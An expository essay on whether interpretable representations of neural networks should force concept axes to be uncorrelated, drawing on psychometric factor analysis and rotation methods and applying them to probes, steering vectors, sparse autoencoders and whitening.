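# Should interpretable representations force concept axes to be uncorrelated?

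## What it means for factors and concept axes to be uncorrelated

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common approach describes the network's internal state with a set of axes, each named after a human concept such as "formal language" or "medicine", and reports how far along each axis an input falls. Many concepts are correlated in the world. For example, contracts use formal language, and tall people tend to weigh more than short ones. Some interpretability methods let their axes correlate as the concepts do, while others force the axes to be uncorrelated.

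Psychologists have argued over the same choice since the 1930s in factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved ones, called factors. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, illustrates the idea with house fires. The number of fire trucks sent to a fire correlates with the damage done because larger fires get more trucks and do more damage. Once an analyst allows for the size of the fire, which is the factor, the correlation disappears. In psychology, the measured variables are typically test scores and the factors are abilities or traits. Nobody can observe these directly, so the analyst has to decide where to place the factors and whether to let them correlate. Psychologists call a solution with uncorrelated factors orthogonal and one with correlated factors oblique.

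### The factor model and its rotational freedom

Let x be the list of measured variables for one person, each with its average subtracted. The factor model is

x = Λf + u

where f is a shorter list of factors, Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, and u is whatever is peculiar to each variable. A loading is the weight with which a factor enters a variable: if vocabulary has a loading of 0.9 on a verbal factor, then a person one unit higher on that factor scores 0.9 units higher on vocabulary, other factors being equal. The model assumes that the entries of u correlate neither with the factors nor with each other.

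From these assumptions the covariances of the measured variables follow in one step. The cross-terms between f and u vanish, which leaves

Cov(x) = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Φ (phi) is the table of correlations among the factors, each of which is usually assumed to have variance 1. Ψ (psi) holds the variances of u. Since Ψ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, any covariance between two different variables comes entirely from ΛΦΛᵀ. When the factors are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and drops out of the formula.

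The trouble is that many different sets of factors produce exactly the same covariances. Mulaik (2004), in *Factor Analysis*, gives the argument in a line. Take any invertible matrix T, replace the loadings Λ by ΛT and the factors f by T⁻¹f, and multiply out:

(ΛT)(T⁻¹f) = Λf

The T in the new loadings ΛT cancels the T⁻¹ in the new factors T⁻¹f for every person in the sample. The new factors have the correlation matrix T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)ᵀ, and substituting it and the new loadings into the covariance formula gives ΛΦΛᵀ, as before. So the fit is identical, and a larger sample would not help, because both descriptions imply the same covariances for the whole population. Covariances alone cannot determine the axes, so choosing one set of factors requires either an assumption about the world or a preference about what makes a table of loadings readable.

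Replacing one set of factors by another in this way is called rotation. Orthogonal and oblique rotations differ in which T they allow. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) points out that an analyst can always start from uncorrelated factors, because the loadings can absorb any dependence among the factors. From there, an orthogonal rotation allows only matrices with TᵀT = I. These turn all the axes together and keep them at right angles, so the factors stay uncorrelated. An oblique rotation allows any invertible T that leaves each new factor with variance 1. Each axis can then turn separately, and the analyst reports the resulting correlations in Φ along with the loadings. Those correlations can be zero, so every orthogonal solution is also an oblique one.

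Oblique rotation has more freedom than orthogonal rotation, so it needs more constraints to give a unique answer. With two factors, an orthogonal rotation has one free angle and an oblique rotation has two. With K factors, the numbers are K(K−1)/2 and K(K−1). One way to add constraints is to fix certain loadings at zero in advance, for instance by assuming that an arithmetic test does not depend on the verbal factor. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) proves that K(K−1) such zeros suffice in the oblique case if they fall in the right pattern, which requires each factor to have at least K−1 variables that it does not influence. The pattern is easy to get wrong. *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric* (2019) shows that conditions the statistician Karl Jöreskog published for this purpose do not guarantee a unique answer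 without an amendment.

### Loadings are not correlations

Revelle (2025), in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, gives an example of this freedom. Revelle fits two factors to eight body measurements of 305 people and reports them unrotated, after varimax (the best-known orthogonal rotation), and after oblimin. Oblimin is an oblique rotation that seeks simple structure, in which each variable loads on few factors and each factor on few variables. One factor relates to length and the other to bulk, and they correlate 0.46 in the oblimin solution. The table gives four of the eight measurements, with the length factor first in each rotated pair. The last column is calculated from the oblimin loadings and the factor correlation.

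| Measurement | Unrotated loadings | Varimax loadings | Oblimin loadings | Correlations with the oblimin factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.89, −0.19 | 0.86, 0.30 | 0.87, 0.08 | 0.91, 0.48 |
| Arm span | 0.89, −0.31 | 0.92, 0.20 | 0.96, −0.05 | 0.94, 0.39 |
| Weight | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.92 | 0.01, 0.94 | 0.44, 0.94 |
| Chest girth | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.12, 0.76 | −0.06, 0.79 | 0.30, 0.76 |

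The observed correlation between height and weight is 0.47, and all three solutions reproduce it. The unrotated solution implies 0.89 × 0.67 − 0.19 × 0.67 = 0.47. The varimax loadings give 0.86 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 0.92 = 0.47, and the oblimin loadings give 0.46 once the factor correlation is included (the difference is rounding). The two rotations differ in where they represent the tendency of taller people to be heavier. Varimax holds the factor correlation at zero, so the tendency has to appear in the loadings, with weight loading 0.22 on length and height loading 0.30 on bulk. Oblimin reduces those two loadings to 0.01 and 0.08 and represents the tendency as the factor correlation of 0.46 in Φ.

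The last two columns of the table show different quantities, which people who read factor analyses often confuse. The correlations between variables and factors are the entries of ΛΦ, the loadings multiplied by the factor correlation matrix. Weight has a loading of 0.01 on the length factor, but its correlation with that factor is 0.01 + 0.46 × 0.94 = 0.44. The loading is the change in weight that goes with a change in length while bulk stays fixed, which is practically nothing. The correlation measures how well one could guess weight from length alone, which is moderately well because long people tend to be bulky. Psychometricians call the table of loadings the pattern matrix and the table of correlations the structure matrix. With uncorrelated factors, Φ is the identity and the two tables are the same. Principal component analysis is a related method whose components are weighted sums of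 the measured variables. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* explains that loadings in this method are regression weights, which equal correlations only when the component scores are uncorrelated and suitably scaled.

According to Mulaik, loadings stay the same when a researcher studies a selected part of the population, but the factor correlations and the entries of ΛΦ change. If the 305 people had all been of similar build, the correlation between length and bulk would have been lower or higher than 0.46, depending on how they were selected, while the dependence of weight on bulk would have stayed the same. A correlation between factors therefore always belongs to a particular population, and fixing it at zero is also a decision about that population.

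Even after an analyst chooses a rotation, the factor model does not determine each person's value on each factor. Steiger stresses that infinitely many sets of factor values fit the same data equally well, a problem separate from rotation. Analysts therefore estimate the values, and Revelle notes that the usual regression estimates of uncorrelated factors can be correlated. Axes in a neural network do not have this problem. An axis is closer to a principal component, because its score is calculated from numbers the network produces, so anyone with the network and a set of inputs can compute the scores on two axes and check whether they correlate.

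### Directions and features inside a network

At each layer, a network represents an input as a vector h of d numbers, its activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the current interest in directions to a 2013 finding about word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was roughly equal to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". This shared difference is a concept direction, a vector in activation space taken to represent a concept (here, gender). The linear representation hypothesis generalises this finding to the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. They also list exceptions, such as the days of the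 week, which some language models represent around a circle that no single direction captures.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as an equation:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each z measures how strongly a feature is present in the text, and each a is that feature's direction. This has the same form as the factor model's Λf, without the leftover u. The directions correspond to the columns of loadings in Λ, and the feature values correspond to the factors in f.

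To read a concept from a network's activations h, researchers train a probe, which is a simple, usually linear, classifier. A linear probe is a vector b, and its concept score for an input is the inner product bᵀh. How well a probe works depends heavily on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on games of Othello, where probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

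Steering instead changes the concept. The experimenter adds a concept direction to the activations and observes how the network's behaviour changes. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over texts that have the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

Both of these need someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. People name the features afterwards by looking at which inputs activate them. One SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased the feature's activation, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

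The dictionary can be larger than d because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. This is the main formal difference from factor analysis, which uses fewer factors than variables. Superposition works because each text involves only a few features. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read all m features approximately, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, the effect that reading or changing one feature has on another. The probe for feature i returns zᵢ(bᵢᵀaᵢ) plus a term zⱼ(bᵢᵀaⱼ) for every other feature j. These extra terms are the interference, and sparsity keeps their sum small.

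SAEs have the same rotational freedom as factor analysis. An SAE rebuilds an activation as Dc, where D holds the dictionary of directions and c the feature scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that replacing D by DB and c by B⁻¹c, for any invertible B, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. B plays the same role as T in factor analysis. The SAE's penalty on having many active features limits this freedom because it differs between most of these alternatives, so it serves the purpose of a rotation criterion. Yao and colleagues add that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not generally eliminate it.

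The second place is the last step of a language model, where the probability of each next word depends on the inner product of a context vector and a word vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the context vectors by its inverse transpose, leaves every output probability unchanged. It generally changes the angles between the word vectors, though. A right angle between two concept directions at this point in the model is therefore relative to one way of measuring angles, and other ways fit the model's outputs equally well.

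### Perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores

The word "orthogonal" causes confusion because it means different things in psychology and interpretability. Psychologists call two factors orthogonal when their values are uncorrelated across people. In interpretability, the word usually means that two direction vectors meet at a right angle. It is safer to use "perpendicular" for directions whose inner product is zero and "uncorrelated" for scores whose correlation over a given set of inputs is zero.

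The algebra shows how far apart they are. Suppose one reads concept A with the vector w_A and concept B with the vector w_B, and let Σ (sigma) be the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of inputs. Then

the directions are perpendicular when w_Aᵀw_B = 0;

the scores are uncorrelated when w_AᵀΣw_B = 0.

Perpendicular axes are guaranteed to have uncorrelated scores only if Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, rotating the axes together can create a correlation. For example, if two perpendicular axes have uncorrelated scores with variances 4 and 1, rotating both by 45 degrees keeps them perpendicular, but the new scores each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) reports this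 problem with partial least squares, a regression method that extracts components one at a time. The method produces uncorrelated scores, but a varimax rotation applied afterwards to make the components readable generally makes the scores correlated, unless it mixes only components of equal size.

Only the second condition depends on the set of inputs. In ordinary web text, "this is about medicine" and "this is formal" probably correlate. A researcher could bring that correlation to zero by assembling a collection with plenty of chatty messages about headaches, without changing the network or either of the two directions. The statement "these axes are uncorrelated" is therefore incomplete until someone names the data.

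Features can also vary independently when their directions have a positive cosine. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for cats and a feature for happiness. In a numerical version of their example, suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happiness direction is (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. Let the cat probe be (1, −0.75) and the happiness probe be (0, 1.25). The cat probe returns exactly 1 on the cat direction and exactly 0 on the happiness direction, and the happiness probe does the reverse. Both features can therefore be read without interference, even though their directions are far from perpendicular. The probes aren't perpendicular to each other either (their cosine is −0.6). Each probe only needs to be perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

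*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes an argument that recurs in work on steering. It calls features with non-perpendicular directions entangled, and states that a change along one will also change the other. In the example, adding the cat direction to an activation raises its projection onto the happiness direction by 0.6 but doesn't change the happiness probe's reading. So the statement is true if the rest of the network detects happiness by projecting onto the happiness direction, and false if it uses something like the probe. The geometry of the directions doesn't show which method the network uses. Yao and colleagues explain that steering vectors and probes are easy to conflate because both are stored as d numbers. But they change in different ways under a change of coordinates, and treating one as the other requires choosing an inner product.

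In a space of several hundred dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) concludes from this that perpendicular representations share nothing and vary independently, and that the learned departures from the right angle carry meaning. The first part of that conclusion rests on confusing the vectors with their scores, since two concepts can have perpendicular directions and still appear in the same texts.

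Methods in use impose one constraint without the other. *Deciphering Personalization* (2025), which explains in words what a personalised image generator has learned, aims to give concepts with distinct meanings perpendicular vectors. Since exact right angles are impractical, it discards a concept as redundant when its vector overlaps too much with the rest, so that "vivid" and "vibrant" do not both appear. This rule does not restrict how often the remaining concepts occur together. Concept whitening instead constrains the scores, by building decorrelation into a layer of the network and aligning the resulting axes with named concepts. Under superposition, neither constraint can hold exactly for all features, because a d-dimensional space allows at most d mutually perpendicular directions and at most d varying linear scores that are uncorrelated with each other.

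### Whitening two correlated concepts

Whitening is a linear transformation after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, state the condition that a matrix W has to meet in order to whiten data with covariance Σ:

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

If a matrix W whitens the data, so does W followed by any rotation. Requiring uncorrelated axes therefore leaves infinitely many choices, and choosing among them requires a further criterion. For named concepts, the natural criterion is that each new axis should stay as close as possible to the concept it is named after. Kessy and colleagues prove that, for variables of equal variance, symmetric whitening, W = Σ^(−1/2), is the only choice that satisfies this criterion.

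Take the simplest case in which the two constraints conflict. Concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, their scores have variance 1, and over the inputs at hand the scores correlate 0.5. Symmetric whitening gives two new axes:

new A = 1.12 × A − 0.30 × B

new B = 1.12 × B − 0.30 × A

These are uncorrelated, as intended, because each axis subtracts some of the other concept. An input with one unit of A and no B now has a value of 1.12 on the axis named A and −0.30 on the axis named B, as though it had a negative amount of B.

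Whitening has moved the two concept directions, which were at a right angle, to (1.12, −0.30) and (−0.30, 1.12), so their cosine is now −0.5. Because WᵀW equals Σ⁻¹, the cosine after whitening is always minus the correlation. Decorrelating the scores has therefore made the directions non-orthogonal, and a stronger positive correlation would push them further apart.

Symmetric whitening also makes the names of the axes a little less accurate. Kessy and colleagues show that the correlations between the new and old variables are the entries of the square root of the original correlation matrix. For two concepts with correlation r, each axis has a correlation of (√(1+r) + √(1−r))/2 with its own concept and (√(1+r) − √(1−r))/2 with the other. At r = 0.5, the axis named A correlates 0.97 with A and 0.26 with B, and most people would accept it as an axis for A. At r = 0.9, the correlations are 0.85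 and 0.53, and the label is doubtful.

| Correlation of A and B before whitening | Cosine of their directions afterwards | Correlation of axis A with concept A | Correlation of axis A with concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The same numbers describe the effect of steering along the new axis. After undoing the whitening, one step along the axis named A changes A by 0.97 and B by 0.26, or by 0.85 and 0.53 with the stronger correlation. Steering along this axis therefore changes B even though the axes are uncorrelated.

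Other whitening methods change the concepts differently. Cholesky whitening, which Kessy and colleagues also describe, can leave B unchanged and make the whole adjustment to A, keeping only the part of A that B does not predict. That part correlates 0.87 with A at r = 0.5, but only 0.44 at r = 0.9. Whitening by principal components produces axes that no longer correspond to A or B individually. For two positively correlated concepts, one axis measures the combined amount of A and B, and the other measures the excess of A over B.

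A whitening matrix is also specific to the data used to compute it. If we apply the matrix for r = 0.5 to new inputs in which A and B are unrelated, the whitened axes have a correlation of −0.5, even though the original axes would have been uncorrelated on those inputs.

Several studies of language models measure angles after whitening, and the cosine rule affects how to interpret those angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, compares concept directions across languages under an inner product adjusted for covariance. If a space has as many features as dimensions, whitening the activations those features produce makes the angles between their directions depend only on how the feature values correlate, not on the original angles. The cat and happiness directions, with their cosine of 0.6, would become perpendicular if cats and happiness were uncorrelated in the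 data. Lee and colleagues cite a related warning that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. A right angle in a whitened space may reflect the data or the transformation, so it is weak evidence that the network itself separates the two concepts.

People who want uncorrelated axes think an axis named after a concept should carry only that concept, so that it can be read or changed without involving the others. Others would let each axis follow its concept even if the axes end up correlated, and would report those correlations too, as researchers report Φ for an oblique rotation.

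## The psychometric case for uncorrelated factors

Uncorrelated factors became the default in psychology partly because computers could find them first. Until the 1950s, analysts rotated factors by hand. They plotted the tests as points, turned the axes a little and checked whether the loadings had become simpler. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) reports that this took weeks or even months, and that background knowledge about the tests could guide every turn. The psychologist Henry Kaiser wrote of hand rotation in 1960, "Scientifically, of course, this was nonsense," and added that it had perhaps given factor analysis its bad name among mathematicians (quoted in a Psychometrika retrospective).

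The alternative was to define the simplicity of a table of loadings with a formula and have a machine find the rotation that scores best. John Carroll published such a formula in 1953. By the end of 1954, Saunders, Ferguson, and Neuhaus and Wrigley had independently proposed others, with different rationales, that give the same orthogonal rotation, which psychologists call quartimax.

George Ferguson supplied the rationale by arguing that a simple table is parsimonious. He considered parsimony in factor analysis analogous to entropy in statistical mechanics and to information in communication theory. He proposed a formal definition of parsimony, hoping it would lead to a definitive solution to the rotation problem.

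### Quartimax and varimax

The squared loadings in a test's row add up to its communality, the share of its variance that comes from the common factors. Orthogonal rotation leaves communalities unchanged, and Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, build on this fact. With two factors, the squared communality of test i is

(λᵢ₁² + λᵢ₂²)² = λᵢ₁⁴ + λᵢ₂⁴ + 2λᵢ₁²λᵢ₂²

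Since the left side is fixed, a rotation that raises the fourth powers must lower the last term, which reaches zero only when the test loads on a single factor. Quartimax therefore maximises the sum of fourth powers over all tests and factors:

Q = Σᵢ Σₖ λᵢₖ⁴

The weakness of Q is that it doesn't matter which factor a test loads on, so all the tests can end up with their large loading on the same one. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, proposed a remedy. As Kiers (2016) explains, maximising Q is equivalent to maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each row of the table, and Kaiser applied the same idea to the columns. With n tests, varimax maximises

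V = Σₖ [ (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ λᵢₖ²)² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor k. It is large when some tests load heavily on the factor and the rest hardly at all, which makes the factor easy to name. The first terms add up to Q/n. The second terms subtract a penalty that grows with each factor's total squared loadings. Orthogonal rotation doesn't change the sum of these totals, so the penalty is smallest when the totals are equal.

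Four hypothetical tests, two verbal and two numerical, show the difference. Tests of the same type correlate at 0.73, and tests of different types correlate at 0.55.

| | Before rotation | After varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.35 |
| Reading | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.80, −0.30 | 0.35, 0.78 |
| Number series | 0.80, −0.30 | 0.35, 0.78 |
| Sum of squared loadings | 2.56, 0.36 | 1.46, 1.46 |
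| Q (quartimax) | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| V (varimax) | 0 | 0.12 |

Before rotation, the squared loadings within each column are all equal, so V is zero. Varimax rotates the axes by 45 degrees and produces a verbal factor and a numerical factor. Quartimax would leave the table unchanged because that rotation lowers Q. The table would keep one large general factor and a small one that contrasts words with numbers.

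The same pattern appears in real data. When Crawford and Ferguson rotated four factors from a widely used battery of 24 mental tests, quartimax gave factors with sums of squared loadings of 6.25, 2.06, 1.76 and 1.32, and varimax gave 3.50, 3.08, 2.44 and 2.36. The varimax factors closely resembled those an expert had found by hand for the same tests, while the quartimax factors did not.

Because the formula uses fourth powers of the loadings, a test with communality 0.6 has four times the influence of a test with communality 0.3. At Saunders's suggestion, Kaiser gave all tests equal weight by dividing each test's row of loadings by the square root of its communality before rotating. The result, normal varimax, is the version in general use.

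Kaiser then argued that the ultimate criterion for a rotation is invariance, meaning that the factors should stay the same when the researcher adds or drops tests. He proved that normal varimax has this property when the tests form two pure clusters, but Kiers points out that it fails with more than two factors. Even with two, invariance is weak evidence for varimax, because any criterion based on column variances has it. In a column with only two different squared loadings, a and b, the variance is q(1−q)(a−b)², where q is the fraction of tests with the first value. Adding tests changes only the multiplier q(1−q), which scales the whole criterion and leaves the best angle unchanged. The Psychometrika retrospective notes that even minimising varimax would satisfy Kaiser's invariance test.

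### Variance that adds up

Uncorrelated factors divide the variance of the tests without overlap. In the table, each varimax factor accounts for 1.46 of the four tests' total variance of 4, and together they account for 2.92. With correlated factors there is an extra term. If a test loads 0.6 and 0.4 on two factors that correlate 0.5, its communality is

0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.76

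and the 0.24 belongs to both factors jointly. Someone who asks how much of the test is verbal then gets no single answer. Principal components are the tidiest case, since their variances add up to the total variance of the measured variables, as the textbook chapter *Exploratory Factor Analysis* shows.

Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) goes further, arguing that five correlated dimensions of personality would explain less variance than five independent ones because they would overlap. That doesn't hold for rotation, which leaves the fit unchanged, so the same five components explain the same total variance whether or not they correlate. Letting them correlate only means that the total can no longer be divided cleanly among them.

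The division of common variance among factors also depends on the rotation criterion. In the 24 tests, the largest factor accounts for 55 per cent of the common variance after quartimax and 31 per cent after varimax, though both solutions are orthogonal and both sets of shares add up to 100 per cent. A finding that one factor explains over half of the common variance may therefore mostly reflect the choice of rotation.

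### Scores for use in a regression

Suppose a researcher wants to predict school grades from verbal and numerical ability. If the two predictors are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the same as it would be with the other predictor left out, and the variances they explain add up. If they correlate at r, this collinearity makes the sampling variance of each coefficient 1/(1−r²) times as large, which is more than double at r = 0.75. Orthogonal rotation seems to remove this problem.

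In practice, the predictors are estimated scores, which can correlate even when the factors don't. In the four-test example, the usual regression estimates of the two varimax factors correlate 0.23. The tests measure what verbal and numerical ability have in common more accurately than the difference between them, so the common part makes up too much of both estimates.

Many researchers skip the estimates and add up scores on the tests that load highest on each factor. In this example, vocabulary and reading form one scale, arithmetic and number series form the other, and the two scales correlate 0.64. The varimax solution represented the relation between the two abilities through the loadings of 0.35. The sums ignore those loadings, so the relation appears as a correlation between the scales.

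Researchers can still get uncorrelated predictors by using principal component scores, which are uncorrelated in the sample that produced them, or factor scores estimated by a method that imposes the same condition. But decorrelating two scores does not improve predictions of school grades, because any invertible recombination of the scores gives exactly the same predictions. Large standard errors on correlated predictors reflect a real shortage of information about which ability matters. Decorrelating the predictors gives smaller standard errors only because the coefficients now describe two different quantities.

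### Counting parameters

An orthogonal solution has no factor correlations to report, which with K factors saves K(K−1)/2 numbers. This looks like an application of Occam's razor, but an oblique solution also needs K(K−1)/2 more conditions to make it unique, which cancels the saving. With n tests, both kinds of solution come to

nK − K(K−1)/2

free parameters, which is the number that Wingersky (1996), in *Parsimonious Factor Analysis*, gives for factor analysis without restrictions on the loadings. Wingersky considers even that number a violation of Occam's razor, because such an analysis estimates as many parameters as it can.

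Only setting loadings to zero reduces the number of free parameters, and correlated factors can then need fewer. In the four-test example, an oblique solution can give each test a loading of 0.85 on its own factor and exactly zero on the other, with a factor correlation of 0.75. These five numbers reproduce all the correlations among the tests. The varimax solution has seven free parameters. Setting its four smaller loadings to zero would leave four, but the model would then predict no correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic, which correlate 0.55. Browne makes the general point that oblique rotation usually reaches a simpler table of loadings because it has more freedom.

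An analyst who fixes enough loadings in advance can test whether factors are uncorrelated. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) applied this test to J. P. Guilford's structure-of-intellect model, which classifies abilities by mental operation, kind of content and kind of product. Guilford had rotated orthogonally and defended the abilities as separate, pointing out that many pairs of ability tests hardly correlate. The paper compared his model with a rival on seven data sets from his own research programme, fitting each model with correlated and with uncorrelated factors. The models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. With correlated factors, Guilford's model fitted better than its rival, so the data supported his classification but not the independence of the abilities.

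### How oblique is oblique enough?

With orthogonal rotation, the analyst doesn't have to decide how far the factors may correlate. This was a serious advantage in the 1950s and early 1960s. According to Browne, early computer programs for oblique rotation tended to push factor correlations towards one until the factors collapsed into each other. Two methods from 1964, orthoblique and promax, avoided the collapse by starting from an orthogonal rotation, but each has a power parameter that the analyst must choose for each data set, and the choice noticeably affects the result. Oblimin also has a parameter, γ, and R-Forge's *References for Rotation criteria* lists a 1979 paper by Robert Jennrich on the admissible values of γ.

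Jennrich and Sampson largely removed this objection in 1966 with direct quartimin, which minimises the complexity of the loadings themselves and has no power parameter to set. Orthogonal rotation involves a similar choice. Crawford and Ferguson showed that quartimax and varimax belong to one family, whose members differ in how they weight simple rows against simple columns. They found no empirical way to pick a single best member, but advised using varimax when the number of factors is uncertain and another member, parsimax, when the analyst is confident of the number.

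By then, using varimax had become a habit. Kaiser routinely kept every principal component with an eigenvalue above one (more variance than a single standardised test) and applied normal varimax. According to a 2016 presentation for the Psychometric Society, a critic disdainfully called this "Little Jiffy". Browne reports that varimax still predominated in leading psychology journals around the turn of the century, and attributes this partly to users who accepted a program's output without question and to reviewers who resisted alternatives.

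The switch to computed criteria also had a drawback, because analysts could no longer use what they knew about the tests. Browne's example is a data set that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone constructed from the height, length and width of thirty imaginary boxes.

He computed 26 nonlinear functions of the three measurements and recovered the three dimensions by rotating the factors by hand. Varimax and direct quartimin both fail on these data because most of the variables depend on more than one dimension.

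### The Big Five as a map

Uncorrelated factors are easier to describe. Their loadings equal their correlations with the tests, so one table can report both, whereas a full report on five correlated factors takes two tables and ten factor correlations. Personality researchers have made extensive use of this simplicity. Their best-known factors are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness or intellect. Saucier (1998) refers to a considerable body of research on how well "five broad orthogonal factors" summarise the adjectives that English speakers use to describe themselves and others. Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992), in *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*, drew ten maps, one for each pair of factors, and placed narrower traits on them as blends of two factors.

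For this purpose, the space matters more than the axes. *Six independent factors of personality variation*, which argues for a rival six-factor model, counts the independence of its factors as a merit but accepts that other researchers may choose different axes within the same six dimensions. That position is reasonable if the goal is to describe the space, but it makes uncorrelated axes a convenience and gives no reason to believe that each axis is a trait with its own causes. Replication Index similarly argues that principal components are useful for classifying traits but not for studying their causes and consequences.

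The scales that psychologists built to measure the Big Five correlate with one another. Replication Index attributes the independence of the five factors to the method used to discover them, which forces factors to be uncorrelated. Saucier instead blamed the correlations between scales mainly on the usual way of constructing them. To show this, he assembled three new sets of markers, which are items chosen to represent each factor. Two of the sets had only 40 items. The new scales correlated markedly less than those of earlier sets of similar length, with no loss of validity.

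The four-test example suggests why this can work for personality. The verbal and numerical scales correlated because every test also loaded positively on the other factor, and those loadings added up when the tests were summed. With trait adjectives, a word that blends extraversion with some agreeableness can be offset by one that blends extraversion with some disagreeableness, so their sum lies close to the extraversion axis. Ability tests seldom allow this, because nearly all of them correlate positively. Saucier's markers therefore show that orthogonal factors can yield nearly orthogonal scales. They are weaker evidence that the traits themselves are unrelated, because he designed the marker sets to keep the correlations low.

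## The psychometric case for correlated factors

Almost any two mental tests correlate positively, even a test of word meanings and a test of skill with geometrical figures. The British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single general ability, which he called g. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, accepted the idea of a general factor as legitimate but considered Spearman's choice of one arbitrary. A researcher can assemble several batteries of tests, each needing only one common factor to explain its correlations, and then find that a mixture of their tests needs more than one. Spearman took the factor behind perceptual tests as the general one. Thurstone saw no statistical reason to prefer it to verbal or arithmetical ability, and proposed treating them all as "related dependent abilities".

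That still leaves the question of where to put the axes. Thurstone's answer was simple structure, which he eventually spelled out in five rules. As Browne lists them, a table of loadings with m factors should meet these conditions:

1. Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one but not on the other.
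4. If there are four or more factors, then for every pair several tests load on neither.
5. For every pair of factors, few tests load on both.

The first rule defines simple structure, and the others are meant to make the solution stable. A test may load on as many as m − 1 factors. Most later rotation criteria favor a stricter pattern, in which each test loads on exactly one factor.

Simple structure is hard to combine with uncorrelated factors when the tests correlate. With a verbal and a numerical factor, under the third rule, some tests should be purely verbal and others purely numerical. If the factors are uncorrelated, the purely verbal tests would have no correlation with the purely numerical ones. Real verbal and numerical tests correlate, so the analyst has to give up either the zero loadings or the uncorrelated factors. In the four-test example, the varimax solution lost the zero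 loadings, while the oblique solution kept them because its factors could correlate.

Thurstone (1944) adds in *Second-Order Factors* that selecting people differently changes the correlation between two factors but not the factors themselves. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated among all applicants to a college that admits people on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the abilities will usually correlate negatively, because someone weak in one needed strength in the other. Orthogonal rotation would then have to return different factors for the admitted students than for the applicants.

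### The box problem

Thurstone tried his method on boxes, whose dimensions are known. He treated each box as a person and each measurement, such as the diagonal of the front face or the area of the top, as a test, and analysed the correlations as if he knew nothing about boxes. He found three factors, which were length, width and height. They correlated positively because large boxes tend to be larger in every direction.

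Later researchers use the 26-measurement version, on which varimax and direct quartimin fail, as a benchmark. Three of the measurements are the dimensions themselves, 21 depend on two dimensions and two depend on all three. Browne tried several other criteria on it, including geomin, which takes the geometric mean of each variable's squared loadings and adds these means up over the variables. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so geomin requires only one zero per variable, as Thurstone's first rule does. The table compares the oblique geomin solution with the best orthogonal one, which came from the minimum entropy criterion. The loadings are in the order height, length, width.

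| Measurement | Orthogonal (minimum entropy) | Oblique (geomin) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.98, 0.04, 0.12 | 0.99, −0.02, −0.01 |
| Length | 0.19, 0.93, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.94, 0.05 |
| Width | 0.14, 0.15, 0.96 | 0.00, 0.06, 0.97 |
| Height × length | 0.71, 0.66, 0.18 | 0.64, 0.64, −0.01 |
| Height × length × width | 0.58, 0.54, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.47 |

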